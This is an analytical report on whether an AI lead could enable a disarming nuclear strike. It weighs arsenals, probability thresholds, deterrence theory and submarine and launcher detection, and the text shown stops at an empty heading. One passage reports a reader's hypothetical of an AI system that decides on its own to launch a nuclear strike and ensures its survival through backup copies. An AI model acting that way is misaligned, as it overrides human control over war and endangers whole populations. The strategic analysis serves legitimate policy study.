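# How large an AI lead a disarming nuclear strike would need against a rival that also has advanced AI

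## What is a disarming strike, and what is a lead?

A disarming strike, also called a splendid first strike, is an attack on a nuclear-armed state that aims to leave it unable to retaliate with unacceptable damage. No state has ever attempted one, largely because every government that considered it had to expect some of the victim's weapons to survive. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that a large enough lead in AI would remove that expectation, and they offer this as a reason to race to build advanced AI first. In this report, the leader is the state that has the stronger AI and is considering a strike, and the laggard is its nuclear-armed rival, whose AI is weaker but close behind. Whether the argument works depends on what the leader would have to destroy and what it would be ahead in.

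### The parts of an arsenal

Nuclear deterrence rests on the secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate devastatingly. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained that striking first is suicidal while both sides have this ability. It also limits what a strong state can extract from a weaker one. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters that Russia cares about enough to take nuclear risks.

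One way states protect their nuclear missiles is to keep them in silos, which are reinforced shafts in the ground. Attackers know where the silos are, so the missiles' survival depends on how hard the silos are to destroy. Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit. Pimpale adds that silos react faster than any other launch platform and have the communications that are hardest to disrupt.

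A mobile launcher is a truck that carries and fires a nuclear missile. It is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is, so its crew keeps it moving and hides it under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. Winter-Levy attributes the difference to politics, saying Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

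Ballistic-missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden underwater, sometimes for months. Britain relies on them alone. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single one that escapes could ruin an otherwise perfect attack. Bombers are the easiest to destroy because they sit at known airfields and survive only if they take off in time. But a government can send them up early in a crisis and still call them back.

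China, the rival that most of the AI argument concerns, has all four. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate its stockpile at about 620 warheads. They describe three new silo fields, a growing force of mobile missiles, submarines refitted with a longer-range missile, and bombers with a new missile that might be nuclear-capable. They also believe that nearly all the warheads are stored apart from the launchers. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that perhaps 34 at most were deployed with operational forces in January 2026. A leader would therefore face a quite different force in an ordinary week than after a month of crisis, when warheads might have been moved to the missiles.

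All of this depends on the nuclear command network, meaning the sensors, command posts and communications that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch. The American network has more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, and fixed and mobile command centres. A working network makes it possible to launch on warning, which means retaliating after the sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Leaders have little time to do this, because a land-based missile takes roughly thirty minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China.

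### Three routes and six requirements

Winter-Levy and Lalwani distinguish three ways to take away a rival's second strike. The leader could destroy the entire arsenal, which means locating every submarine and mobile launcher. It could disable the command network, so that crews with working missiles never receive an order to launch. Or it could build missile defences so good that the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to get anything through.

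*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an earlier essay by Pimpale, divides the problem in nearly the same way, based on the assumptions behind mutual assured destruction. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, they must have weapons left to launch, and the retaliation must do harm that the attacker cares about. Deterrence fails if any one of these conditions is not met. The conditions also cover cases that the three routes leave out, such as a government that nobody expects to retaliate, or an attacker with enough shelters for its population to survive retaliation. The essay also uses the standard terms counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces (and its military more widely) rather than its cities, and decapitation, which means counterforce aimed solely at the leadership and its command network.

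A leader would probably combine these routes. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack on the command network might only delay a response, but the delay could give the leader time to track submarines and launchers. Missile defence could intercept a few missiles that the strike had missed. In principle, though, one route could be enough. A leader that could permanently disable every command post, and be sure that no crew would fire without orders, would not need to find any submarines.

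Pimpale's 2026 article lists six requirements for a disarming strike, which the attacker must meet simultaneously: (1) prevent launch on warning, either by using weapons that arrive very fast or by disabling the warning system; (2) locate the submarines in real time and destroy them all within minutes; (3) locate and destroy the mobile launchers; (4) destroy every silo; (5) defend against whatever missiles survive; and (6) overcome the nuclear taboo, leaders' deep reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. The list omits bombers, presumably because an attack without warning would catch most of them on the ground.

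Having to succeed at these tasks simultaneously makes a disarming strike harder. If the leader had a 90 percent chance of complete success at each of the first four tasks, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 66 percent chance of succeeding at all four. Real chances would not be independent, since a botched attack on the warning system would give the rival time to launch from every silo. Pimpale notes, however, that the stronger the leader's missile defence is, the less thorough the rest of the strike has to be, though how incomplete a strike the leader could tolerate is a hard question.

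Unlike the other obstacles, the taboo is not something a sensor or interceptor can remove, but Pimpale still expects technology to weaken it. Cold War missiles were so inaccurate that they needed large warheads, whose fallout would have killed millions. With targeting errors of a few metres, he argues, an attacker could use very low-yield weapons and kill perhaps tens of thousands. History gives this some support. When only the United States had usable atomic weapons, several senior officers advocated a preventive war on the Soviet Union, and Pimpale records that Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. But American leaders also had two concerns that greater accuracy would not address. According to Winter-Levy, they doubted the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want the country to be seen as the aggressor.

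According to Pimpale, the other requirements have been out of reach because they are too expensive. It is physically possible for a state to watch every ocean or put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, and that a country with an AI lead could then pursue several such projects at once.

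### What it means to be ahead

That forecast moves quickly from being ahead in AI to being ahead in weapons. People use "lead" to mean either of these, or at least two things in between.

A time lead is the number of months the laggard will need to reach the leader's current AI capability. A capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the laggard's on the same date. The faster AI is improving, the larger the capability gap that a given time lead produces. A six-month lead may separate two almost interchangeable systems if progress is slow, but two systems of quite different power if AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Pimpale distinguishes between a "fast takeoff" and a "slow takeoff". In a fast takeoff, AI would go from human level to strongly superhuman within hours or weeks, putting the first developer far ahead of everyone else. He thinks that large language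 models, the technology behind today's leading systems, point at best to a slow takeoff over months or years, in which several projects could be advancing at once, none with a massive lead.

The speed of military research depends on more than the quality of a country's AI. Better AI helps the leader's laboratories reach a workable design sooner, but so do more chips to run the AI on, test ranges and physical experiments. A laggard with slightly weaker models but far more of these other resources might not be behind in research at all.

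A lead can also be in fielded equipment, such as satellites in orbit and interceptors ready to fire, with crews who know how to use them. On the day of a strike, the leader can use only what it has fielded. The fielding time is the time between having capable enough AI and having a working, deployed military system. It could be short for software. Winter-Levy observes that a state might use AI to process intelligence it already collects, and that its rivals might not notice. Fielding a fleet of underwater drones or a shield of interceptors would take much longer, and everyone would see the construction.

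The space race shows that an early lead in a technology may not become an advantage in fielded systems. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, but by 1980, according to Long's *History, Strategy, and Technology* (2026), it lagged far behind the United States in satellites for early warning and intelligence. Long does not think anyone has properly explained why this happened to a country with its natural resources and brilliant scientists and engineers.

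Pimpale's cost argument assumes that AI makes only the leader's weapons cheaper. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the other side. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one, which heavily favours the attacker. In his example, AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, because the rival lacks the AI advantage. That is reasonable if the rival has no comparable AI. But a rival a few months behind would also be automating its engineering, and its missiles, decoys and launchers would be getting cheaper too.

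### The claim that a lead would be decisive

The boldest claims concern superintelligence. In this literature, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at roughly human level across intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes it as billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the smartest human scientists. He expects it about one year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, which condenses his essay series.

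Aschenbrenner's series did much to spread the idea that such a lead would be decisive. In its chapter on military power, *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he writes that the advantage would likely be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". In his account, better sensors would find mobile launchers and the quietest current submarines. Tiny drones would sabotage the adversary's nuclear forces from inside its territory, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

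Aschenbrenner gives three figures for how long a lead this would take, with varying confidence. A lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. "A couple years" would mean complete dominance, and he uses this figure in the passage on nuclear deterrents. If AI improves explosively, he finds it plausible that "mere months" could be enough.

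Aschenbrenner credits the Gulf War coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years comes to roughly 20 or 30 years of technology, but a lead of one year comes to only ten and a lead of six months to five. Shorter leads would therefore require either much faster progress or some other mechanism. For a lead of months, he does propose other mechanisms: superhuman hacking that shuts down a rival's forces, drones that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons. Elsewhere in the chapter he treats a two-month lead as a neck-and-neck race in which new weapons on both sides repeatedly destabilise deterrence, so he can hardly mean that any lead would be enough.

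Iraq was also an easier opponent than a nuclear-armed rival with advanced AI would be. It had no nuclear weapons and was not a few months from acquiring the coalition's technology. The coalition lost 31 tanks and still won overwhelmingly, but a leader that missed 31 warheads in a disarming strike might lose its largest cities. Aschenbrenner compares the leader throughout with "pre-superintelligence" militaries, but a rival close behind might soon have superintelligence too.

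Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how many months of lead their claim requires. They compare a state in "sole possession" of superintelligence with the Spanish conquerors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. Sole possession is a stricter condition than a lead, because it ends once the rival has a superintelligence of its own. They also distinguish two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways, such as crippling their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear deterrent would stay intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance, and is the only one of the two that includes the power to disarm.

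Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race to superintelligence, argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because other states could keep pace with gradual progress, and it would have to be able to undermine nuclear deterrents.

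Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to hold despite advances in AI. The leader would need to be nearly certain of destroying the laggard's submarines, launchers and silos all at once, with no chance to rehearse. The laggard could restore doubt with decoys or with netting over its roads, neither of which requires frontier AI. They do allow that a "vulnerability window" could open if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. During this window, the leader's new capability would work and the laggard would not yet have countered it.

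## How close to complete must the strike be?

Suppose a leader has the same probability, p, of destroying each of N hidden weapons, and that the attempts are independent. Its probability of destroying them all is p^N. With ten submarines and a 95 percent chance of destroying each, that is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. There is therefore about a 40 percent chance that at least one submarine survives, and one could be enough to ruin the attack.

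To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all ten submarines, the leader would need about a 99.5 percent chance against each. To destroy a hundred mobile launchers with the same confidence, it would need about 99.95 percent against each. Raising the chance against each submarine from 95 to 99.5 percent means missing one in two hundred instead of one in twenty. If the laggard builds ten times as many launchers, the leader must miss only a tenth as often to keep the same confidence. These requirements don't depend on how the two sides' AIs compare, so a leader whose AI is far better than the laggard's might still miss one submarine in twenty and fall short.

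Destroying every target can be hard even when none of them can move. Glaser and Fetter (2016) calculated the odds for an American strike on the roughly 20 silo-based missiles that China then had. They put the chance that none would survive at 55 to 95 percent, and the chance that no more than one would survive at at least 90 percent. The 55 percent figure corresponds to about a 97 percent chance of destroying each silo. If the United States could detect its own missiles' failures and quickly launch replacements, the chance of destroying every Chinese missile in a silo rose to at least 90 percent.

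### When one mistake spares many weapons

Glaser and Fetter's figures hold only if the United States has identified every working silo. Real plans depend on assumptions like this one, and a wrong assumption can leave many weapons intact at once. For example, in a published exchange with Glaser and Fetter (Green, Long et al. 2017), Green and Long argue that the crews of Chinese mobile launchers would struggle to stay off the radio for long, because they have to coordinate movement, fuel and rest with their support vehicles. A leader that relied on those transmissions might find nearly every launcher, but it might lose track of them all at once if the crews had learned to operate in silence.

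If the leader has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of the ten submarines and failures are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one survives, but almost no chance that more than three do. If everything instead depends on a single assumption that has a 95 percent chance of being right, the leader has a 95 percent chance of destroying all ten and a 5 percent chance of destroying none. An average of half a submarine survives in both cases. Correlation makes a perfect strike more likely, but it also makes it more likely that the whole force survives.

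Correlated failures are also harder to fix. If two shots at a target each have an independent 5 percent chance of failing, both will fail only once in 400 attempts on average. But if the first shot misses because the target's location was wrong, a second shot at the same location will miss too. If the strike depends on a basic assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, its chance of success cannot exceed 90 percent, however good the sensors and missiles become. To do better, the leader would have to test the assumption or find a second method that does not depend on it.

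### When would a strike be worth the risk?

The chance of success a strike needs depends on what the leader could gain and lose. Tan (2026) gives a simple break-even condition in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Most of the paper is about the race to build AGI. Tan argues that fear of a catastrophe does not slow the racers if it would harm winner and loser alike. He uses the nuclear case as a contrast, because a state that holds back from a nuclear strike can expect to survive.

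Let π be the probability that the strike succeeds, I what it costs to carry out, and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. The strike pays only if the value of the prize, V, satisfies

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

This follows from comparing a strike with waiting. A strike brings an expected gain of πV, minus expected damage of (1 − π)D and the cost I. Tan sets the value of waiting at zero, so striking is better only if the total is above zero.

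Suppose that retaliation would do the leader 100 units of harm and the strike itself would do 1. A strike with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines has a 60 percent chance of destroying them all, and at those odds the benefit of success would have to exceed 68 units to justify the strike. The threshold falls to 6.3 units at a 95 percent chance of overall success and to about 2 at 99 percent. Some governments might well think that disarming a rival for good is worth 6 percent of a national catastrophe, so a one-in-twenty chance of failure would not deter every government.

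The most important thing the formula leaves out is that waiting may be dangerous too, and a modest fear of attack removes most of the reason for restraint. Suppose the leader sees a 5 percent chance that, if it waits, the laggard will strike first and do the same 100 units of damage. Waiting is then worth minus 5, and the break-even prize for a strike with a 95 percent chance of success falls from 6.3 to about 1.

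The formula also treats success as all or nothing, whereas a real strike could leave one warhead or two hundred. It assumes that the leader knows π and is risk-neutral, meaning that it would accept a 1 percent chance of losing everything as readily as the certain loss of 1 percent of what it has.

### Can anyone know the chance of success?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that a strike would depend on a huge amount of equipment working as intended and on people carrying out thousands of tasks. Automating those tasks would add more hardware and software that could fail. The strike would happen once, in conditions nobody has met before, and nobody could rehearse it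 against the real target. The managers of a national air traffic system also run something very complex, but they learn from every day's flights.

The missing tests matter because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If 5,000 steps all had to work, and each had a 99.99 percent chance of working, the whole operation would succeed about 61 percent of the time. At 99.999 percent per step, that would rise to about 95 percent. Engineers would need at least tens of thousands of trials to tell these two cases apart for a single step. The example overstates the risk of failure, since many steps have backups and Fearon accepts that a plan could survive some minor equipment failures. But the backups would not have been tested in combination either.

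Better simulation can reduce part of this uncertainty. A leader can test-fire its missiles, practise tracking its own submarines, and check its predictions about the laggard's launchers against later satellite images. With better AI, it would learn more from this evidence, and after some years it might have good reason to be confident that it can find the laggard's weapons in peacetime.

The leader would know much less about how the laggard's forces behave under attack. Winter-Levy, in the 80,000 Hours interview, gives the example of malware aimed at a nuclear command network. The leader could not test it on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. It would have to build a virtual or physical copy, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of some of the most closely guarded systems in the world. Fearon makes the same point about forecasts in general.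 AGI might improve them, but without real cases for comparison, it would be very hard to tell a better forecast from a misleading one. Some choices are also unpredictable in principle. If a submarine captain chose a patrol route by tossing a coin in private, no AI could predict it, and the leader would have to track the submarine instead.

A rival whose AI is only a few months behind might well have penetrated the attacker's military systems, which gives the attacker another reason to doubt that its strike would succeed. Fearon observes that as cyberattacks on military systems become more common, commanders lose confidence in their own complex operations because they cannot rule out that an enemy has already penetrated the systems they rely on.

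A wrongly confident government could still strike. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's claim to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. A president might be tempted to accept it if the system had been right about everything else for years. But unlike the system's earlier answers, this claim couldn't be checked until the missiles had landed.

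A cautious government could account for this doubt in Tan's formula. Suppose its analysts report a 99 percent chance of success, but the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that their model is badly wrong and the strike would fail. The overall chance of success is then about 89 percent, which raises the break-even prize in the earlier example from 2 units to about 13.

### How many survivors would still deter?

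Several writers who take advanced AI seriously expect some weapons to survive a strike. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks that even a well-executed strike would probably miss a few submarines, launchers or missiles, and counts on missile defence to stop the surviving missiles. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would be unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads. The leader would then have to decide how many surviving warheads it could tolerate.

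Strategists have argued for sixty years about how complete a disarming strike must be. Winter-Levy describes two schools. The first, which dominates among academics, holds that an arsenal deters as long as a small part of it would survive. On this view, destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent could still devastate the United States. China has about 620 warheads, so 10 percent would be 62 and 5 percent would be 31. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought even less would be enough to deter. Glaser and Fetter quote him as saying that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one city "would be recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder".

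The second school, damage limitation, has long guided American policy. Its supporters see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think a state should be able to reduce its losses even if it cannot prevent them. Green and Long write that a state with this ability would come out of an all-out nuclear war as a "functioning, if brutalized, society", while its opponent would not. They add that the ability can be useful without being certain, because an opponent who believes the stronger state has a reasonable chance of limiting its losses will also believe that state is readier to gamble.

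The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has turned this into a theory of crises, in which the state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run greater risks and therefore tend to get its way. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) disputes this theory. It re-examines four crises that supporters cite as evidence, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, and concludes that the people responsible for nuclear decisions found superiority irrelevant at best, and at worst a source of dangerous pressure. These cases give good reason to doubt that a partial advantage wins crises. They are weaker evidence about a state that could destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear forces, since by Preble and Ruiz's own account no American president facing the prospect of nuclear war thought that kind of dominance was achievable.

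Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a strike with different alternatives. Glaser and Fetter explain that deterrence depends on how the consequences of attacking compare with those of not attacking. In peacetime, not attacking means that no cities are lost, so the prospect of losing even one will usually deter an attack. Damage limitation becomes relevant when a government is in a severe crisis or war and believes that a massive attack may be coming. It must then choose between possibly suffering a first strike and definitely suffering a weakened retaliation. In the 1960s a US secretary of defense wrote that the Soviets would "lose their deterrent" if the United States could cut its expected deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter think this was probably wrong. They regard 120 million deaths as a much worse outcome, but they cannot see what a president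 would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million lives that he would not do at the risk of 120 million.

A lead too small to tempt the stronger state to strike in normal times might tempt it in a crisis. The crisis would also make the strike harder, because the laggard would put its forces on alert. Glaser and Fetter warn that this could push the stronger state to attack early, before it loses the opportunity.

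Neither school can say exactly where the threshold is. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American analysts thought that would take 200 one-megaton warheads. The figure reflected the point at which more warheads would do little more damage, not how much the Soviet government would tolerate. Later estimates that included fires found that 70 such warheads could kill 20 percent of the Soviet population, and that 40 could kill the same share of the American population. Glaser and Fetter use 40 megatons as the upper end of their range for meaningful damage limitation. Their lower end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. If these hit the centres of the ten largest American cities, they would nearly end economic activity in areas that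 produce more than a third of the country's output.

The choice of standard greatly affects how well the technology must perform. The table again assumes a hundred mobile launchers and independent failures. It shows what chance of destroying each launcher the leader would need to be 95 percent sure of staying within its limit.

| Most launchers the leader would let survive | Chance needed against each |
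|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% |
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 97.4% |
| 10 | 94% |

A leader that could accept ten survivors could tolerate a miss rate about 120 times that of a leader that could accept none. If every six months of AI progress halved the leader's miss rate and the laggard did not respond, the more tolerant leader would be ready about three and a half years before the stricter one. The six-month figure is invented, and a real laggard would respond, but disagreements about acceptable losses could easily matter more than disagreements about the speed of AI progress.

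### Leaders that would accept more damage

Tan's formula also shows how a leader's tolerance for damage changes the chance of success it requires. Rearranged, the condition for striking is that π must be greater than (D + I) / (D + V). Suppose the prize (V) is worth 10 units and the strike itself (I) means a loss of 1. A government that puts the damage from retaliation (D) at 1,000 units needs about a 99 percent chance of success, or 99.9 percent against each of ten submarines. One that puts the damage at 100 needs about 92 percent, or 99.1 percent against each submarine. One that puts it at 10, equal to the value of the prize, needs only 55 percent, or about 94 percent against each submarine.

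*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* and the discussion beneath it suggest that the lead a government would need depends on what kind of government it is. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author argues that a democratic United States would not try to overpower China unless it was almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. An authoritarian government, on this view, would have fewer qualms about sacrificing its people for long-term security, so it could act with a smaller lead. The author also worries that automation will weaken restraint in every country, because once machines run the factories and the armed forces, a government whose own members are safe has less practical reason to protect its civilians. The author expects this to lead to riskier bargaining more than to deliberate nuclear attacks.

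The claim about authoritarian governments is plausible but hard to test. Such a government may care less about public opinion, but it still needs its capital, its security forces and its industry, and losing a few cities could bring it down. Fearon notes that people have debated since the nuclear age began how much to fear highly risk-tolerant leaders. He thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely because few circumstances would make one seem worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

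The commenter the author was replying to goes further and imagines an AI system that decides for itself whether to strike. Copies of it could be spread across many places, and any that were lost could be restored from backup after the war. It might accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild. An AI with those goals would need a much smaller lead than any human government. But it would also need computers, electricity and factories to make replacements. People run all of these today, and many of the facilities are in or near the cities that retaliation would hit. Until machines could rebuild that industry without human help, a few dozen surviving warheads would threaten the AI too.

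## Does better AI find submarines and mobile launchers?

To destroy a hidden weapon, the country with the AI lead needs a sensor to pick up some trace of it, an analyst or a program to recognise the trace, and a location that stays accurate until a warhead arrives. Better AI helps most directly with recognition. It can also lead to cheaper or better sensors, but water, cloud and distance impose some physical limits that are the same for both sides.

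Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations in peacetime, so an attack without warning would have to find only the few submarines at sea. The attacker would also have to find the launchers once the laggard sends them out, either in a crisis or permanently because it has begun to fear for its submarines.

### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

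A launcher or submarine that moves at speed v for a time t after it was last seen could be anywhere within a distance vt of that point, so the area to search is roughly π(vt)². The table assumes that the launcher drives at 40 km/h and the submarine cruises at 10 km/h.

| Time since last sighting | Area for a launcher | Area for a submarine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.4 km² | 0.1 km² |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 9 km² |
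| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 79 km² |
| 12 hours | 724,000 km² | 45,000 km² |

Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the real search would cover only part of the circle, but the search area would grow in much the same way. Halving the time since the last sighting cuts the area to a quarter, and doubling the launcher's speed quadruples it.

Radar satellites currently pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale. After a pass, the leader still needs time to analyse the image, decide to attack and deliver the weapon. AI could cut the analysis to seconds, and more satellites could close the gap between passes. Neither would shorten a land-based missile's half-hour flight, during which the launcher could drive another 20 kilometres. The leader would need weapons launched from much closer, or weapons that can change course in flight and satellites that track the launcher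 until impact.

### Launchers on the road

Most proposals for following launchers rely on synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes that a satellite collects along its orbit into a detailed image. It works at night and through cloud. Pimpale explains that most of these satellites used to be unable to image moving objects, but with better signal processing, even commercial ones can now image moving trucks. The United States plans to begin launching satellites for continuous vehicle tracking in 2028. Pimpale thinks a constellation that could follow trucks across a whole country could be built today without any AI advantage. The main obstacle to tracking launchers in the open is therefore a shortage of satellites.

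AI matters more for telling launchers apart from other traffic. Suppose a country has 100 launchers on its roads and a million other trucks. Software that mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher would produce 1,000 false alarms, ten for every real launcher. If the error rate fell to one in 100,000, it would produce only ten. A better model could reduce errors that much if the radar images contain enough detail to distinguish the vehicles.

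The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology had already made arsenals much easier to attack. According to the abstract of a talk by Lieber at King's College London, more accurate weapons and "a revolution in remote sensing" have undercut hardening and concealment, the two main ways states have protected their weapons since the nuclear age began.

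Studies that modelled the laggard's countermeasures reached conclusions less favourable to the leader. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that Space Radar, a proposed American system, could continuously track China's DF-31 missiles if China took simple countermeasures, though Li concluded that the missiles might not survive an attack by the huge American arsenal. *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, linked models of when space radar could track launchers, what it would cost and how a defender could counter it. MacDonald found that many countermeasures were cheap or already available, and thought it unlikely that current or future radar satellites would seriously endanger mobile missiles.

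Several countermeasures don't require advanced AI. The simplest is to move launchers only between satellite passes, but this stops working once there are enough satellites to watch continuously. Keeping launchers in deep valleys works for longer, because radar satellites look sideways and mountains block their view. The laggard could also cover its roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and add opaque cloth to block cameras. Pimpale, who draws on later work by MacDonald, thinks covered roads are probably the most effective countermeasure. He thinks a defender could put such measures in place within a few months.

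The leader could respond with satellites that use lasers to detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh. The laggard could then switch to electric launchers or seal its tunnels and filter the air. Each round would cost the laggard more. Pimpale compares the end result to the shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned as too expensive. The leader might still not know where each launcher was, but it would know where the tunnels were and could attack their whole length. Its success would then depend on how many warheads it had for each kilometre of tunnel, and better AI would matter much less.

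The laggard could also attack the satellites. If jamming or destroying them lengthened the time between sightings from one minute to thirty, the search area would become 900 times as large. A country can build the necessary jammers, missiles or lasers without frontier AI. But destroying satellites in peacetime could start the war that the laggard wants to avoid, and a jammer's transmissions reveal its location. The leader can also spread its sensors over hundreds of small satellites, so that losing a few would not leave a gap in coverage.

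States can also respond to better detection by building more launchers. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, Russia and China are all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, and warns that states may expand their arsenals in response.

### Why seawater defeats most sensors

Radio waves and light fade quickly in seawater, but sound travels well, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without giving away the listener. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, an undersea warfare specialist at the Brookings Institution, reports a Chinese navy study of how well American systems could hear submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage between Japanese islands. The study estimated that a large array of microphones on the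 seabed could hear a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90. An array towed behind a ship would hear a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometres. Unlike a mobile launcher, a submarine becomes easier to find when it moves faster. Submarine crews find it so hard to hear other submarines that a British and a French one, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

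AI can pick fainter signals out of the noise, but the noise keeps changing. Stefanick notes that it can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer in the middle of the South China Sea. Near Hainan, where China has a submarine base, a small change in direction can alter the loss of sound by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Published neural networks still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the background. Even after a clear detection, the leader may not know what kind of submarine it has found. Passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from other kinds, according to Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies.

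Ocean warming could sharply reduce sonar range in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific, according to modelling by NATO scientists reported in EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*. Warmer surface water bends sound down into cooler layers, away from many sensors.

In the most recent academic assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concluded that only AI processing of passive sonar could improve detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades.

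Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. But the sound weakens further on its way back, so the submarine can hear the searcher from much farther away than the searcher can detect it, and has time to leave.

The other sensors don't rely on sound, but each has its own limit. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and ordinary instruments can detect this from about a kilometre away. Some developers claim that quantum sensors can detect it from 6 kilometres. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting a submarine from 60 kilometres instead of 6 would take a sensor a thousand times as sensitive.

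Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint pattern that a submerged submarine's wake leaves on the surface. This works best when the submarine is shallow and fast and the sea is calm, so a captain can avoid detection by going deep and slowing down. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably detect a deep, slow submarine without many false alarms.

Laser sensors measure light reflected from below the surface. Pimpale says that they can detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, and that China is working on a system for 500 metres. The sensors don't work through cloud, which covers 50 to nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait on average. Pimpale says the leader could wait for a clear day, but it would need clear skies over every submarine at about the same time. If five patrol areas were each clear 40 percent of the time, independently of one another,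 all five would be clear at once only about 1 percent of the time.

The least certain possibility is neutrino detection. A submarine's reactor gives off about 10^18 neutrinos a second, and no shielding can stop them. They pass through detectors almost as easily, which is why one leading detector uses 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale is somewhat optimistic because physicists have recently detected reactor neutrinos with a 3-kilogram target, and because a speculative quantum effect might allow far smaller detectors. Distance would still be a severe problem. At 100 kilometres, about 800 of the submarine's neutrinos would cross each square centimetre every second, compared with about 65 billion from the Sun. Very advanced AI might find a way around this or confirm that none exists.

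### Finding a submarine and keeping hold of it

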